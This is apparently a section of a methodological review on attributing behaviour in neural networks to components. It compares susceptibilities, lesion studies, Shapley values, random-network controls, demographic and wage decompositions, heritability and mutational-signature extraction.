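### Susceptibilities

The LLC can't show whether a head promotes a prediction or opposes it. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, addressed this with susceptibilities, which measure how a component responds to a small shift in the data. For a head C and a data shift,

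χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where φ is the rise in the ordinary loss when only C's weights vary, ΔL is the loss on the shifted data minus the ordinary loss, and the covariance is over the sampled weights. This is closely related to the rate at which the head's refined LLC changes as the data shifts.

Baker and colleagues also computed χ for individual tokens and subtracted each head's average. A negative result means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less likely, so the head seems to support predicting that token. A positive result suggests that the head suppresses that prediction.

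They applied this to the same 3-million-parameter model and used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in the results. The first pattern was nearly uniform across heads and accounted for 95.3 percent of the variance in layer 0 and 99.1 percent in layer 1. The second accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 percent, but in all four training runs it separated the induction heads, the previous-token heads and the current-token head from all the others. Keeping only the first pattern would have lost this distinction.

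These results extend the head study without correcting it, and they share its main weakness. Baker and colleagues write that the effect of the sampler's settings on susceptibilities "remains poorly understood". They also compared susceptibilities with the effect of zero ablation on individual tokens, for two heads and two kinds of text, and found almost no correlation. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information. But it also means that a token's susceptibility didn't predict what removing the head would do to that token, although zero ablation is a crude standard.

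Researchers have since applied the method to somewhat larger models. Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B at one checkpoint, for about $5,000. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) plotted 780,000 susceptibility vectors from a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, one for each token in its context, and found clusters for patterns such as sentence openings, mathematics and code-like syntax. These clusters show which patterns in the data a model responds to, but they don't identify the component behind a change in behaviour.

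### From a diverging curve to a driver

Researchers can use a head's diverging score to decide where to look, but not to identify what caused a change in behaviour, because disturbing the head's trained weights can't show how much of that change came from training them.

Wang and colleagues came closest to testing what drives the scores when they investigated an unexpected curve. They measured the heads against the predictions of a one-layer transformer, which can learn only fairly simple sequences. On this measure, the scores of the memorising heads in layer 0 fell sharply late in training. The researchers guessed that these heads were shifting from simple sequences to helping layer 1 with harder ones. Head 0.7, for instance, first completed words such as "transformation" and later helped to match brackets. A head's role can change during training, much as circuits moved during fine-tuning.

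They tested the guess with path patching on artificial sentences with brackets. They ablated the memorising heads of layer 0 only in the input to head 1.5, the main bracket-matching head. With nested brackets, this raised the loss starting at about the point in training where they had predicted the change of role. With unnested brackets, the effect was small by the end of training.

This shows that head 1.5 had come to depend on the earlier heads, but not how much of the improvement in bracket-matching came from changes to any one head's weights. To measure that, researchers could copy head 0.7's weights from the final network into the checkpoint at step 8,500, and vice versa. Heads 0.7 and 1.5 seem to work together, so researchers would also need to swap both at once.

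## Lesion experiments and Shapley values in neuroscience and in networks

Neurologists inferred what parts of the brain do from the effects of injuries, or lesions, long before researchers ablated attention heads. Both methods have trouble with parts that compensate for each other or work only in combination. One remedy, developed partly for lesion data, is to average a part's contribution over many combinations of lesions. Researchers now use it on artificial networks.

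### Single and double dissociations

When damage to one brain area impairs speech production but not comprehension, neurologists call this a single dissociation. It suggests that the two abilities depend on different areas, but production might just be harder, so that any moderate injury would affect it first. A double dissociation adds patients with the opposite pattern, which a difference in difficulty can't explain. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the classic example, in which lesions in Broca's area impair production and lesions in Wernicke's area impair comprehension.

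Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that each ability has its own module. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a substantial literature in which double dissociations emerged in distributed networks without clearly separate components.

The effects of an injury can also mislead researchers about what the damaged area normally does. Other areas may take over its work, as backup heads do in GPT-2, so a deficit may appear only when several areas are damaged. A lesion may also cut fibres that pass through an area, leading researchers to attribute to that area a function performed elsewhere.

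A second brain injury sometimes reduces the harm done by the first. In the Sprague effect, damage to a cat's visual cortex impairs its vision, and a later lesion in the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, can partly restore it. Suppose a cat's vision scores 10 when it is healthy, 2 after the first lesion and 7 after both. The first lesion makes the cortex look responsible for 8 of the 10 points, but the cat scores 7 with a damaged cortex when the colliculus is damaged too. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, conclude that, strictly speaking, one can infer an area's contribution only from all combinations of intact and injured areas.

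### The Donkey Kong transistor

Nobody knows the right answers for the brain to check neuroscience's methods against, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried those methods on a system that engineers fully understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, then removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each game.

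Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. At most 385 transistors, or 11 percent of the total, affected some games but not others, including those that stopped only one game.

The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and none of them is specific to a game. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to label a transistor a Donkey Kong transistor because removing it stops only that game, even though pairing it with one that stops only Space Invaders would make a textbook double dissociation. One game presumably depends on an operation that the others don't need while starting up, and a fourth game might need it too. The 1,565 transistors that seemed irrelevant may likewise matter for other programs, or other transistors may be able to replace them.

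Measuring activity was no better. Jonas and Kording show five examples of transistors whose switching rates depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of the five was directly involved in setting that brightness.

### Replies to the microprocessor study

Jonas and Kording accept that brains are more redundant than microprocessors and in many ways more specialised, but they see little reason to expect the same methods to be more meaningful when applied to brains.

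Another reply is that starting a game involves too many operations to be a good choice of behaviour. Jonas and Kording accept this too, and think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. A narrow task such as name completion is closer to a single repeated operation than a broad benchmark is.

One can also object that locating a function was never supposed to explain it. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) make this point about artificial networks using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. To understand a cash register, we need to know that it adds, what procedure it uses, and which physical parts carry out that procedure, and lesions mainly help with the third.

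Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, respond most directly, blaming the practice of removing one part at a time. They evolved a small network to play Space Invaders, and it scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. Removing neuron 0 had little effect. But cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, even though removing the neuron removes this connection too. The neuron inhibits itself through this connection, so it presumably harms performance when it can't. The network couldn't relearn during the experiment, so plasticity doesn't explain the result.

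### Averaging over every order

Fakhar and Hilgetag's alternative is multi-perturbation Shapley analysis. It uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Let v(S) be the network's score when only the parts in S are intact. Start with every part removed and restore them one by one in some order. Each part's contribution in that order is

v(parts already restored, plus this one) − v(parts already restored)

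The Shapley value is the average of this over all possible orders. In the two-part example from the beginning, the score is 0 with neither new part, 2 with A, 0 with B and 6 with both:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| **A first** | 2 − 0 = 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| **B first** | 6 − 0 = 6 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| **Average** | 4 | 2 |

Shapley values always sum to the total change. Interchangeable parts get equal values, a part that never matters gets zero, and a part's values for two measures of performance add up to its value for the sum of those measures. No other way of dividing the total has all of these properties.

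But the division hides how the parts work together. Here are three networks with the same Shapley values, 4 for A and 2 for B:

| Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | +4 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 | −4 |

In the first network the parts depend on each other, in the second they work independently, and in the third they partly duplicate each other. Removing A from the complete network leaves a score of 0, 2 or 4, depending on the network, and the Shapley values don't show which. The formula splits the interaction equally between the two parts, so A's value in the first network is 2 + 4/2.

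In the network that played Space Invaders, the Shapley analysis ranked neuron 0 first and traced its importance to its connection with itself. Fakhar and Hilgetag say that single lesions gave biased results, but whether they did depends on the question. For someone who wants to delete neuron 0 and leave everything else alone, the single lesion correctly showed that not much will happen. In a separate analysis of paired lesions, they also found a handful of pairs in which the second lesion repaired the damage from the first, as in the Sprague effect.

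Shapley values wouldn't have solved the microprocessor problem either. Suppose Donkey Kong starts only if all of 1,700 particular transistors are intact, and the others don't matter. If the transistors are restored one at a time in random order, one of them makes a difference only if it is the last of the 1,700 to be restored, so each gets 1/1,700 of the credit. A supposed Donkey Kong transistor, which only that game needs, would get the same credit as one that every program needs, and we couldn't tell from the values what either transistor does.

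### Neurons in a digit classifier

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied the method to several kinds of network. The simplest network recognised handwritten digits using one hidden layer of 5 to 200 neurons. They trained it with and without regularisation, here a penalty on large weights.

In a network with 200 neurons trained with regularisation, removing the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 had no effect. Without regularisation, accuracy was still 50 percent after the top 40 were removed.

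Neurons with large weights do not always contribute most, though people often assume they do. In unregularised networks with up to about 50 neurons, roughly the number the task required, average weight size had almost no correlation with contribution. The correlation was higher in larger networks, and it was high at every size under the L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to nearly zero. Only an intervention can show whether weight size is a usable estimate of contribution in a given network.

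### The 256 experts of Mixtral

The largest network Dixit and colleagues studied was Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight modules, called experts, and a router that sends each token to two of them. The researchers estimated how much each of the 256 experts contributed to arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities.

The model averaged 87.8 percent accuracy on these tasks. Removing one expert near the start of the network cut accuracy by 16 percent, while removing the other seven experts in the same layer made no significant difference. The researchers then ranked the experts by their contributions to arithmetic, removed some of them, and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which it normally scored about 65 percent.

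| Experts removed | Effect on GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| The lowest-ranked one | Slight increase |
| The five lowest-ranked | 4% drop |
| The 70 lowest-ranked | 14% drop |
| One high-ranked expert | About the same drop as for the lowest 70 |
| The 40 highest-ranked | Accuracy falls to zero |

It is impressive that the ranking carried over to word problems, since it came from plain sums with large numbers. Dixit and colleagues suggest that many low-ranked experts are redundant. These experts may also do work that maths problems don't require, much like the transistors that three games didn't need.

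These results don't show that the Shapley analysis was necessary. Removing each of the 256 experts separately would also have found the one whose removal caused a 16 percent drop in performance. A good test would compare removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts with removing 70 random ones, and with removing the 70 that did the least harm when removed individually. The study compared only low-ranked with high-ranked experts.

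*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) ranked the 17,216 filters (pattern detectors) of the image classifier Inception-v3. Removing the top 10 lowered accuracy from 74 to 38 percent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 percent. As a control, 20 random filters were removed, which had no effect.

### The Index of Distributed Computation

Dixit and colleagues also wanted one number for how widely a network spreads its work. If cᵢ is the Shapley value of neuron i and N is the number of neurons, their Index of Distributed Computation is

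pᵢ = cᵢ² / (c₁² + c₂² + … + c_N²)

D = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_N log p_N) / log N

D is 0 if one neuron contributes everything and 1 if all neurons contribute equally. D was higher without regularisation. Among the digits, it was highest for 9 and lowest for 1, which the researchers interpret as a difference in complexity.

The index discards the sign of each contribution and how the parts interact. Contributions of 4 and 2 give p = 0.8 and 0.2, so D = 0.72. Contributions of 4 and −2 also give 0.72, although the second neuron now harms performance. Because D depends only on Shapley values, it is also 0.72 for all three networks in the table above, whether their parts cooperate, work independently or duplicate each other.

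Squaring also makes the work look more concentrated. If one neuron contributes 10 points and 100 others contribute 1 each, the small contributors account for 91 percent of the total but only half of the weight in the index. D is then 0.65, compared with 0.97 without the squaring.

Network size also affects D, despite the division by log N. If 20 neurons contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, D is 0.77 in a network of 50 neurons and 0.57 in a network of 200. Dixit and colleagues found that D fell as networks grew, which could happen even if the number of contributing neurons stayed the same.

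### Dead salmon and random networks

Brain imaging can also produce results that look meaningful but aren't. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, the signal in some parts of its brain seemed to track the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 tests and the usual 5 percent threshold, about 500 will look significant by chance.

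*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar check for neural networks. Run the whole analysis on the real network and on B randomised copies of it, then compute

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 4 of 100 random copies match the real network, p is 5/101, just under 0.05. Heap and colleagues used random networks in much the same way to test scores for sparse autoencoders.

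The paper applies this check to probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property from a layer's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than 100 randomised versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised versions. In another model, Pythia-160m, a probe could explain about 45 percent of the variance in the coordinates of places from the token embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them. If the probes had been compared only with guessing, the layers would have seemed to add information that was already in the input.

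A fully random network is less useful as a control for lesion experiments because it can't do the task, so lesions can't lower its performance. The paper also suggests reinitialising a single block or using a partly trained checkpoint, which suits questions about what training changed.

Another example in the paper shows that controls for false positives don't solve the problem of redundancy. Parts A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and so does one containing only B, so the two can't be separated by faithfulness or by a preference for small circuits. Removing either part alone doesn't change the output, but switching A on when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that A affects it. A Shapley analysis would detect both parts and give each half of the credit, but it would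 do the same if the output required both.

### Too many combinations

A network with n parts has 2ⁿ combinations of intact and removed parts, and neurologists can't choose which ones to observe. Zavaglia and colleagues had data from 148 stroke patients and divided each hemisphere into eight regions, which gives 256 combinations per hemisphere. They had 77 lesion patterns for the left hemisphere and 72 for the right, so they trained a model to predict the scores for all 256. A linear model worked best. If such a model adds up a fixed effect for each region, its predictions contain none of the interactions between regions that motivated the method.

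Researchers can test any combination of components in an artificial network, but Mixtral's 256 experts have about 10⁷⁷ combinations. Dixit and colleagues therefore sampled 1,000 random orders of the experts, which took almost nine days on one graphics processor even with the weights reduced to 4-bit precision. Ghorbani and Zou saved time by skipping networks too damaged to work and by concentrating on filters near the boundary of the top group. Each shortcut reduced the work by roughly a factor of ten.

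Sampling also introduces error. The experts' Shapley values sum to at most 87.8 points of average accuracy, so they average at most about 0.34 points each. If an expert's contribution has a standard deviation of 5 points across orders, the standard error after 1,000 orders is 5/√1000, or 0.16 points. The 95 percent interval would be about 0.3 points either way, nearly as large as the average contribution. Such an analysis could easily identify one very important expert, but the order of the middle and lower ranks would be mostly noise. The error would also affect the Index of Distributed Computation, because squaring makes random errors around zero positive, which can make idle parts look active.

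### Networks that never occur naturally

Removing a part can also put the rest of the network into a state that it never reached in training. To limit this problem, Ghorbani and Zou replaced each filter's output with its average instead of zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compares damaged language models with patients who have lost language abilities. Because lesions can have this effect, it treats the pattern of errors after a lesion as the result of a stress test, not as evidence of what the removed part normally does.

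Shapley analysis makes the problem worse because it removes many parts at once. When experts are added in random order, each joins a network that on average lacks half of the others. Mixtral scored zero on GSM8K without its top 40 experts, so many of these networks can probably do very little. An expert's value then partly reflects how it behaves in badly damaged networks that nobody would use.

To study a change caused by fine-tuning, researchers could replace each part with its base-model version instead of removing it. Each order of replacement would then start with one working network and end with another, as in the example with A and B. The hybrids in between could still behave in ways that neither model does, but they would probably be less damaged than a network with half its parts missing.

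## Decomposition in demography, economics and genetics

Demographers often compare two populations in much the same way as other researchers compare a base model with its descendant. Both populations are complete, and the task is to find which differences between them account for a difference in some total. Here are two invented populations, with death rates per 1,000 people:

| | Share young | Death rate, young | Share old | Death rate, old | Overall death rate |
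|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Population 1** | 80% | 1 | 20% | 10 | 2.8 |
| **Population 2** | 50% | 0.5 | 50% | 8 | 4.25 |

Population 2 has lower death rates among both the young and the old, but its overall rate is higher because it has many more old people. Anyone who used the overall rate to judge which population has better health care would probably pick the wrong one. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

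*Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* (Das Gupta, 1993) describes the traditional remedy, which is to recompute both overall rates with the same age structure. With population 1's ages, the rates are 2.8 and 2.0, so population 2's is 29 percent lower. With population 2's ages, they are 5.5 and 4.25, so it is 23 percent lower. Both comparisons now correctly show a lower rate in population 2, but the size of the difference depends on which population's ages we use.

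We could also take the ratio of the death rates within each age group first, then average the ratios. Population 2's rate is 0.5 times population 1's among the young and 0.8 times among the old. Weighted by population 1's ages, these ratios average 0.56, so population 2's death rate is 44 percent lower by this measure. Keiding and Clayton cite discussions of this distinction, between a ratio of averages and an average of ratios, from as early as 1934. The same choice substantially changed the faithfulness score of the name-completion circuit.

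### Dividing a rise of 1.45

To find out what accounts for the difference of 1.45 between the two overall rates, we can combine each population's ages with each population's death rates:

| | Population 1's death rates | Population 2's death rates |
|---|---|---|
| **Population 1's ages** | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| **Population 2's ages** | 5.5 | 4.25 |

Starting from population 1, this gives three parts:

composition = 5.5 − 2.8 = +2.7

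rates = 2.0 − 2.8 = −0.8

interaction = 1.45 − (2.7 − 0.8) = −0.45

The interaction is negative because population 2 has more old people, the age group in which its death rate is further below population 1's. The extra old people therefore add fewer deaths at population 2's rates than they would at population 1's.

The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published both a three-part and a two-part method in 1955. As Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, explain, the two-part version has no interaction term because it weights each difference by the average of the two populations:

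composition = (−0.3 × 0.75) + (0.3 × 9) = +2.475

rates = (0.65 × −0.5) + (0.35 × −2) = −1.025

Here 0.75 and 9 are the average death rates of the young and the old, and 0.65 and 0.35 are their average shares. The results again sum to 1.45. Each part receives half of the interaction, which is also how Shapley values divide it when there are two parts.

The answer depends on this choice because the effect of ageing depends on the death rates at each age. Giving population 1 the older age structure raises its death rate by 2.7, while giving population 2 the younger one lowers its rate by 2.25. The average size of the two changes, 2.475, describes neither population, so a planner who wants to know what ageing would do to population 1 needs the figure of 2.7.

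In Kitagawa's two-part version, composition accounts for 171 percent of the difference. The share can exceed 100 percent because the lower death rates offset the excess, so we shouldn't read it as progress towards a complete explanation. Kitagawa warned that a difference between two rates is unlike the total variance in a regression, where adding variables "explains" more of the total.

As the number of factors grows, the interactions quickly outnumber the separate effects. Ten factors have 1,013 possible interactions. Das Gupta's manual for the US Census Bureau includes an example with ten factors. Its method divides the interactions among the factors, which keeps the result readable but doesn't show which factors matter only in combination.

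### Explained and unexplained wage gaps

In 1973, the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a method for splitting a difference in average wages with regression. Suppose the average hourly wage depends only on years of experience:

Group A: 10 + (1.00 × 20 years) = 30

Group B: 10 + (0.60 × 15 years) = 19

Write x for average experience and b for the extra pay per year of experience. The gap of 11 is then

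b_B(x_A − x_B) + x_B(b_A − b_B) + (x_A − x_B)(b_A − b_B) = 3 + 6 + 2

The first term is the effect of group A's extra experience at group B's pay, the second is the effect of the difference in pay for the experience group B has, and the third is the interaction. Researchers often report only two parts, the gap "explained" by characteristics and the "unexplained" remainder. They then have to choose a reference group, whose pay per year sets the value of the extra experience:

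| Reference | Explained | Unexplained | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 5 | 6 | 45% |
| **Group B** | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| **Average of the two** | 4 | 7 | 36% |

Oaxaca used the unexplained part of the wage gap between men and women to estimate discrimination. But this part also includes the effects of anything the regression leaves out, such as differences in occupation. The explained part can reflect discrimination too, for instance if women have less experience because employers refused to hire them. The usual warning is therefore that the method accounts for a gap without identifying its cause.

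Oaxaca and Sierminska show that Kitagawa's method is a special case of Oaxaca-Blinder, in which the outcome is yes-or-no (such as death), the explanatory variables are categories, and the regression is ordinary linear regression. Such a regression can describe the death rates as a baseline for one age group plus a difference for the other, but which group to use as the baseline is another arbitrary choice. If the young are the baseline, the rates part of −1.025 splits into −0.5 for the baseline and −0.525 for the age difference. If the old are the baseline, the same total splits into −2 and +0.975, so the part credited to the age difference changes sign.

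### Combinations that nobody observed

The interaction in the wage example has the same form as the one in Zhou's four-cell test on networks. Combining each group's experience with each group's pay gives average wages of 30, 22, 25 and 19, and

30 − 22 − 25 + 19 = 2

These decompositions differ from Zhou's in how researchers obtain the four numbers. Nobody observed the wages of 22 and 25, which come from a formula. If employers paid group B on group A's terms, more of its members might stay in work and gain experience, which the formula ignores. The death rate of 5.5 is also calculated, and it assumes that population 1's hospitals could treat many more old people equally well. Zhou built and ran the corresponding hybrid networks, so all four numbers were measurements.

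Researchers who carry out the swap must still choose a reference. For the instruction-tuned models, a Kitagawa-style average of the late layers' effects after the two early states would be 1.599 logits, which doesn't describe the effect after either state. Zhou instead recommends reporting the effect after the base state, the effect in the fine-tuned model, and the interaction. Zhou also cautions that the interaction is not the total effect of fine-tuning and doesn't show that a particular training stage changed a particular layer.

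Researchers who can swap parts can also swap other parts as a control. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) compared checkpoints from different stages of training, which reacted differently to biasing cues in a prompt. It copied attention patterns, the weights that attention heads give to earlier tokens, from one checkpoint into another. Where the checkpoints differed measurably, swapping the patterns in a band of middle layers transferred 48% to 78% of the difference. Swapping them in random sets of six layers transferred less than 30% in all 80 tests.

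In the first version of this control, a programming error made six of the eight random sets overlap with layers under study, and one control reached 0.47 although the researchers had predicted that all would stay below 0.3. The later sets excluded those layers. A demographer can't run an equivalent control, which would mean giving a country random death rates.

### Shares of variance and shares of causation

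Geneticists often divide the variance of a trait within a single population into a share associated with genetic differences, called heritability, and a share associated with the environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Lewontin (1974) argued that these shares don't measure how much each factor contributes to the trait. If two men each lay bricks, we can measure how much of the wall each one built by counting his bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work this out by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick.

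Analysis of variance splits each individual's deviation from the population average:

deviation = genetic part + environmental part + interaction + remainder

The genetic part is the average for everyone with the same genes, minus the overall average, and the environmental part works the same way. Both averages depend on who lives where. For example, suppose two varieties of a plant grow to these heights in centimetres:

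| | Poor soil | Rich soil |
|---|---|---|
| **Variety 1** | 10 | 20 |
| **Variety 2** | 10 | 10 |

Lewontin calls a table or curve of this kind a norm of reaction. It stays the same in all the populations below, where variety and soil are independent:

| Population | Due to variety | Due to soil | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Half variety 1, half rich soil** | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| **Half variety 1, 90% rich soil** | 82% | 9% | 9% |
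| **90% variety 1, half rich soil** | 9% | 82% | 9% |

The share due to variety ranges from 9 to 82 percent, although the plants respond to soil exactly the same way. If all the plants were in rich soil, the share would be 100 percent, but moving them to poor soil would eliminate the difference between the varieties. High heritability therefore doesn't mean changing the environment would have little effect. If it did, Lewontin points out, inherited disorders of metabolism would be incurable.

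Removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. In the first population the variance is 18.75. Putting every plant in rich soil removes all differences in soil but raises the variance to 25.

These problems disappear if genes and environment have purely additive effects, so that the difference between two varieties is the same in every soil. Researchers sometimes justify this assumption by pointing to a small measured interaction between genes and environment. Lewontin replies that the interaction may be small in a population living in a narrow range of environments but large elsewhere. When fruit-fly larvae were raised at three temperatures, the survival curves of many genotypes crossed, so the genotype that survived best depended on the temperature. He also rejects the defence that additive effects are a good first approximation, because an approximation around the current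 average may fail for an intervention that moves far from it.

Lewontin accepts some uses of analysis of variance, such as predicting how fast selection will change a population. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's examples for blurring the line between effects and measurable factors. According to Taylor, this obscures how hard it is to get from observed differences between varieties to the genetic and environmental factors behind them. The criticism concerns that later step of the research and does not affect the arithmetic above.

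Shares of variance in network experiments depend on the sample in the same way. Hase and colleagues, for instance, attributed 94.7 percent of the variance in editing success to the choice of layer, but most of that share came from including the last layer. Researchers can, however, measure a network's norm of reaction more directly than a person's. Nobody can test the same human genotype in many environments, as Lewontin notes, but anyone with a network's weights can run identical copies of it on many prompts.

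### Mutational signatures

The parts in these examples, such as age groups and soils, were known in advance. Cancer geneticists often have to learn the parts from data, as researchers do with sparse autoencoders. Processes such as tobacco smoke damage and faulty DNA repair tend to produce different kinds of mutation, and a tumour accumulates mutations from several such processes. A mutational signature is the pattern one process leaves.

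The most common scheme counts 96 types of single-letter mutation. There are six kinds of substitution, with four possible letters on each side (6 × 4 × 4 = 96). If M is a table of these counts with one column per tumour, researchers look for two smaller tables such that

M ≈ S × A

Each column of S is a signature, and A gives the number of mutations each signature contributed to each tumour. No entry in either matrix may be negative. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder writes activations as strengths multiplied by dictionary vectors.

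The factorisation may have many solutions. Suppose there are only two types of mutation, and one tumour has 6 of the first type and 4 of the second, while another has 4 and 6. Two signatures, each containing a different one of the types, fit the data perfectly. Two signatures that mix the types 80 to 20 and 20 to 80 also fit perfectly, with about 6.7 mutations from one signature and 3.3 from the other in each tumour. We can't determine from the fit alone which pair is real.

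### A hundred reruns

Islam, Díaz-Gay and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering novel mutational signatures by de novo extraction with SigProfilerExtractor*, present a tool that handles this problem with repeated runs. By default it works as follows:

1. Try every number of signatures from 1 to 25. For each number, factorise the data 100 times, with a random start and slightly different randomly resampled counts each time.
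2. Group the results into clusters, with one signature from each run in every cluster. The average of a cluster becomes the consensus signature.
3. Compute each signature's stability, which is high if the members of its cluster resemble each other more than they resemble the nearest other cluster. The scale runs from −1 to 1. For whole genomes, the average must be above 0.80 and no signature may be below 0.20.
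4. Find the largest number of signatures that passes, then choose the smallest passing number whose reconstruction errors are not significantly worse.
5. Compare the signatures with COSMIC, a public catalogue of more than 100 reference signatures. Report a signature as new only if no combination of catalogue signatures can reproduce it.

Islam and colleagues compared this tool with 13 others on simulated tumours with known signatures. They counted a signature as found if its cosine similarity to a true one was at least 0.90. That threshold is less strict than it sounds, because two random lists of non-negative numbers have an average similarity of about 0.75. In the hardest noiseless simulations, with at least 25 true signatures, their tool scored about 0.90 on a measure that combines missed and false signatures, and all the others scored below 0.80. The tool's developers also designed the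 test, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

The choice of how many signatures to extract matters a great deal. In simulations with 30 true signatures, a competing tool called SignatureAnalyzer found 26 without noise and 96 with 10 percent noise, and its score fell from 0.76 to 0.07. Islam and colleagues blame the tool's automatic method for choosing the number.

They then analysed 23,827 real cancers and found four new signatures. One of them, SBS92, was nine times as common in bladder cancers from people who had smoked as in those from people who had never smoked. It also appeared in separate data from normal bladder tissue, with a similarity of 0.98. A second appeared in independent data with a similarity of 0.88, below the threshold the researchers used in their simulations. They classified a third as a possible artefact because they couldn't confirm it elsewhere.

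The data also determine which signatures a tool can find. SBS92 disappeared when the researchers reduced the bladder genomes to their exomes, the small part that codes for proteins. Few SBS92 mutations fall in the exome, so someone studying only exomes could wrongly conclude that the process behind them is absent.

### High stability with the wrong signatures

A signature that reappears in every run can still be wrong. *Unravelling the instability of mutational signatures extraction via archetypal analysis* tested SigProfilerExtractor on simulated tumours, repeating each test ten times. These are the results for one scenario:

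| Simulated tumours | Tests that found every true signature | Average stability | Lowest stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 of 10 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 500 | 0 of 10 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 5,000 | 0 of 10 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 8 of 10 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

Stability was highest in the smaller samples, where the tool never found all the signatures. Perhaps it consistently merged similar signatures, which would produce a stable but wrong answer. Reconstruction error wasn't a clear guide either. It was only 13 percent higher with 5,000 tumours than with 10,000, although none of the tests with 5,000 found every signature.

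Checking results against a catalogue helps only if the catalogue is sound and the check is independent. *The repertoire of mutational signatures in human cancer*, a large analysis behind a version of COSMIC's reference catalogue, ran most factorisations 1,024 times but relied on human judgement to choose the number of signatures. *Common anti-cancer therapies induce somatic mutations in stem cells of healthy tissue* chose the number by comparing its results with signatures already reported in the same tissues. This is a sensible use of earlier knowledge, but the resulting agreement can't count as independent confirmation.

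The catalogue also influences which processes researchers detect. When SigProfilerExtractor decomposes a signature into catalogue entries, it starts with two whose mutations accumulate with age, and it adds certain biologically related entries as a group. It would not report a new process as new if the process resembled a mixture of known ones.

The method also assumes that signatures add up. Islam and colleagues cite an exception in cancers that have lost both polymerase proofreading and mismatch repair, two ways cells correct copying errors. The mutation pattern in these cancers is not the sum of the patterns that each defect produces alone. A factorisation could extract it as another signature, with no indication that it comes from an interaction.

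### Stability checks for learned dictionaries

Researchers who learn dictionaries from networks have made some similar checks on a smaller scale. Jiralerspong and Bricken ran a crosscoder five times, and Bushnaq and colleagues ran their method with different random seeds. Both groups found that some components don't reliably reappear. By contrast, Wang and colleagues reported ten persona latents in GPT-4o from a single sparse autoencoder.

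A stability score for each latent is more useful than an average over the whole dictionary, because someone looking for a driver needs to know whether the particular latent they plan to edit would reappear in another run. The matching method also matters, because several latents can match the same one if each takes its best match, whereas SigProfilerExtractor allows each signature only one partner per run. SigProfilerExtractor's thresholds don't carry over to dictionaries. Unlike signatures, dictionary vectors can have negative entries, so two random ones in a large model have a similarity near zero, compared with 0.75 for random signatures.

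Networks also have no equivalent of COSMIC, and artificial data with known features can only partly substitute for it. But researchers can ablate or amplify a latent and observe the result, while the link between SBS92 and smoking rests on comparing smokers with non-smokers.

Dictionaries for neural networks are retrained fewer times partly because of the compute required. SigProfilerExtractor looks for at most 25 signatures by default, while training the GPT-4o dictionary of 2.1 million latents 100 times would take 13.6 trillion tokens. But some dictionaries for networks are tiny. The sparse autoencoders that Venhoff and colleagues trained on reasoning steps had only 5 to 15 latents, so running them 100 times on resampled sentences should be feasible.
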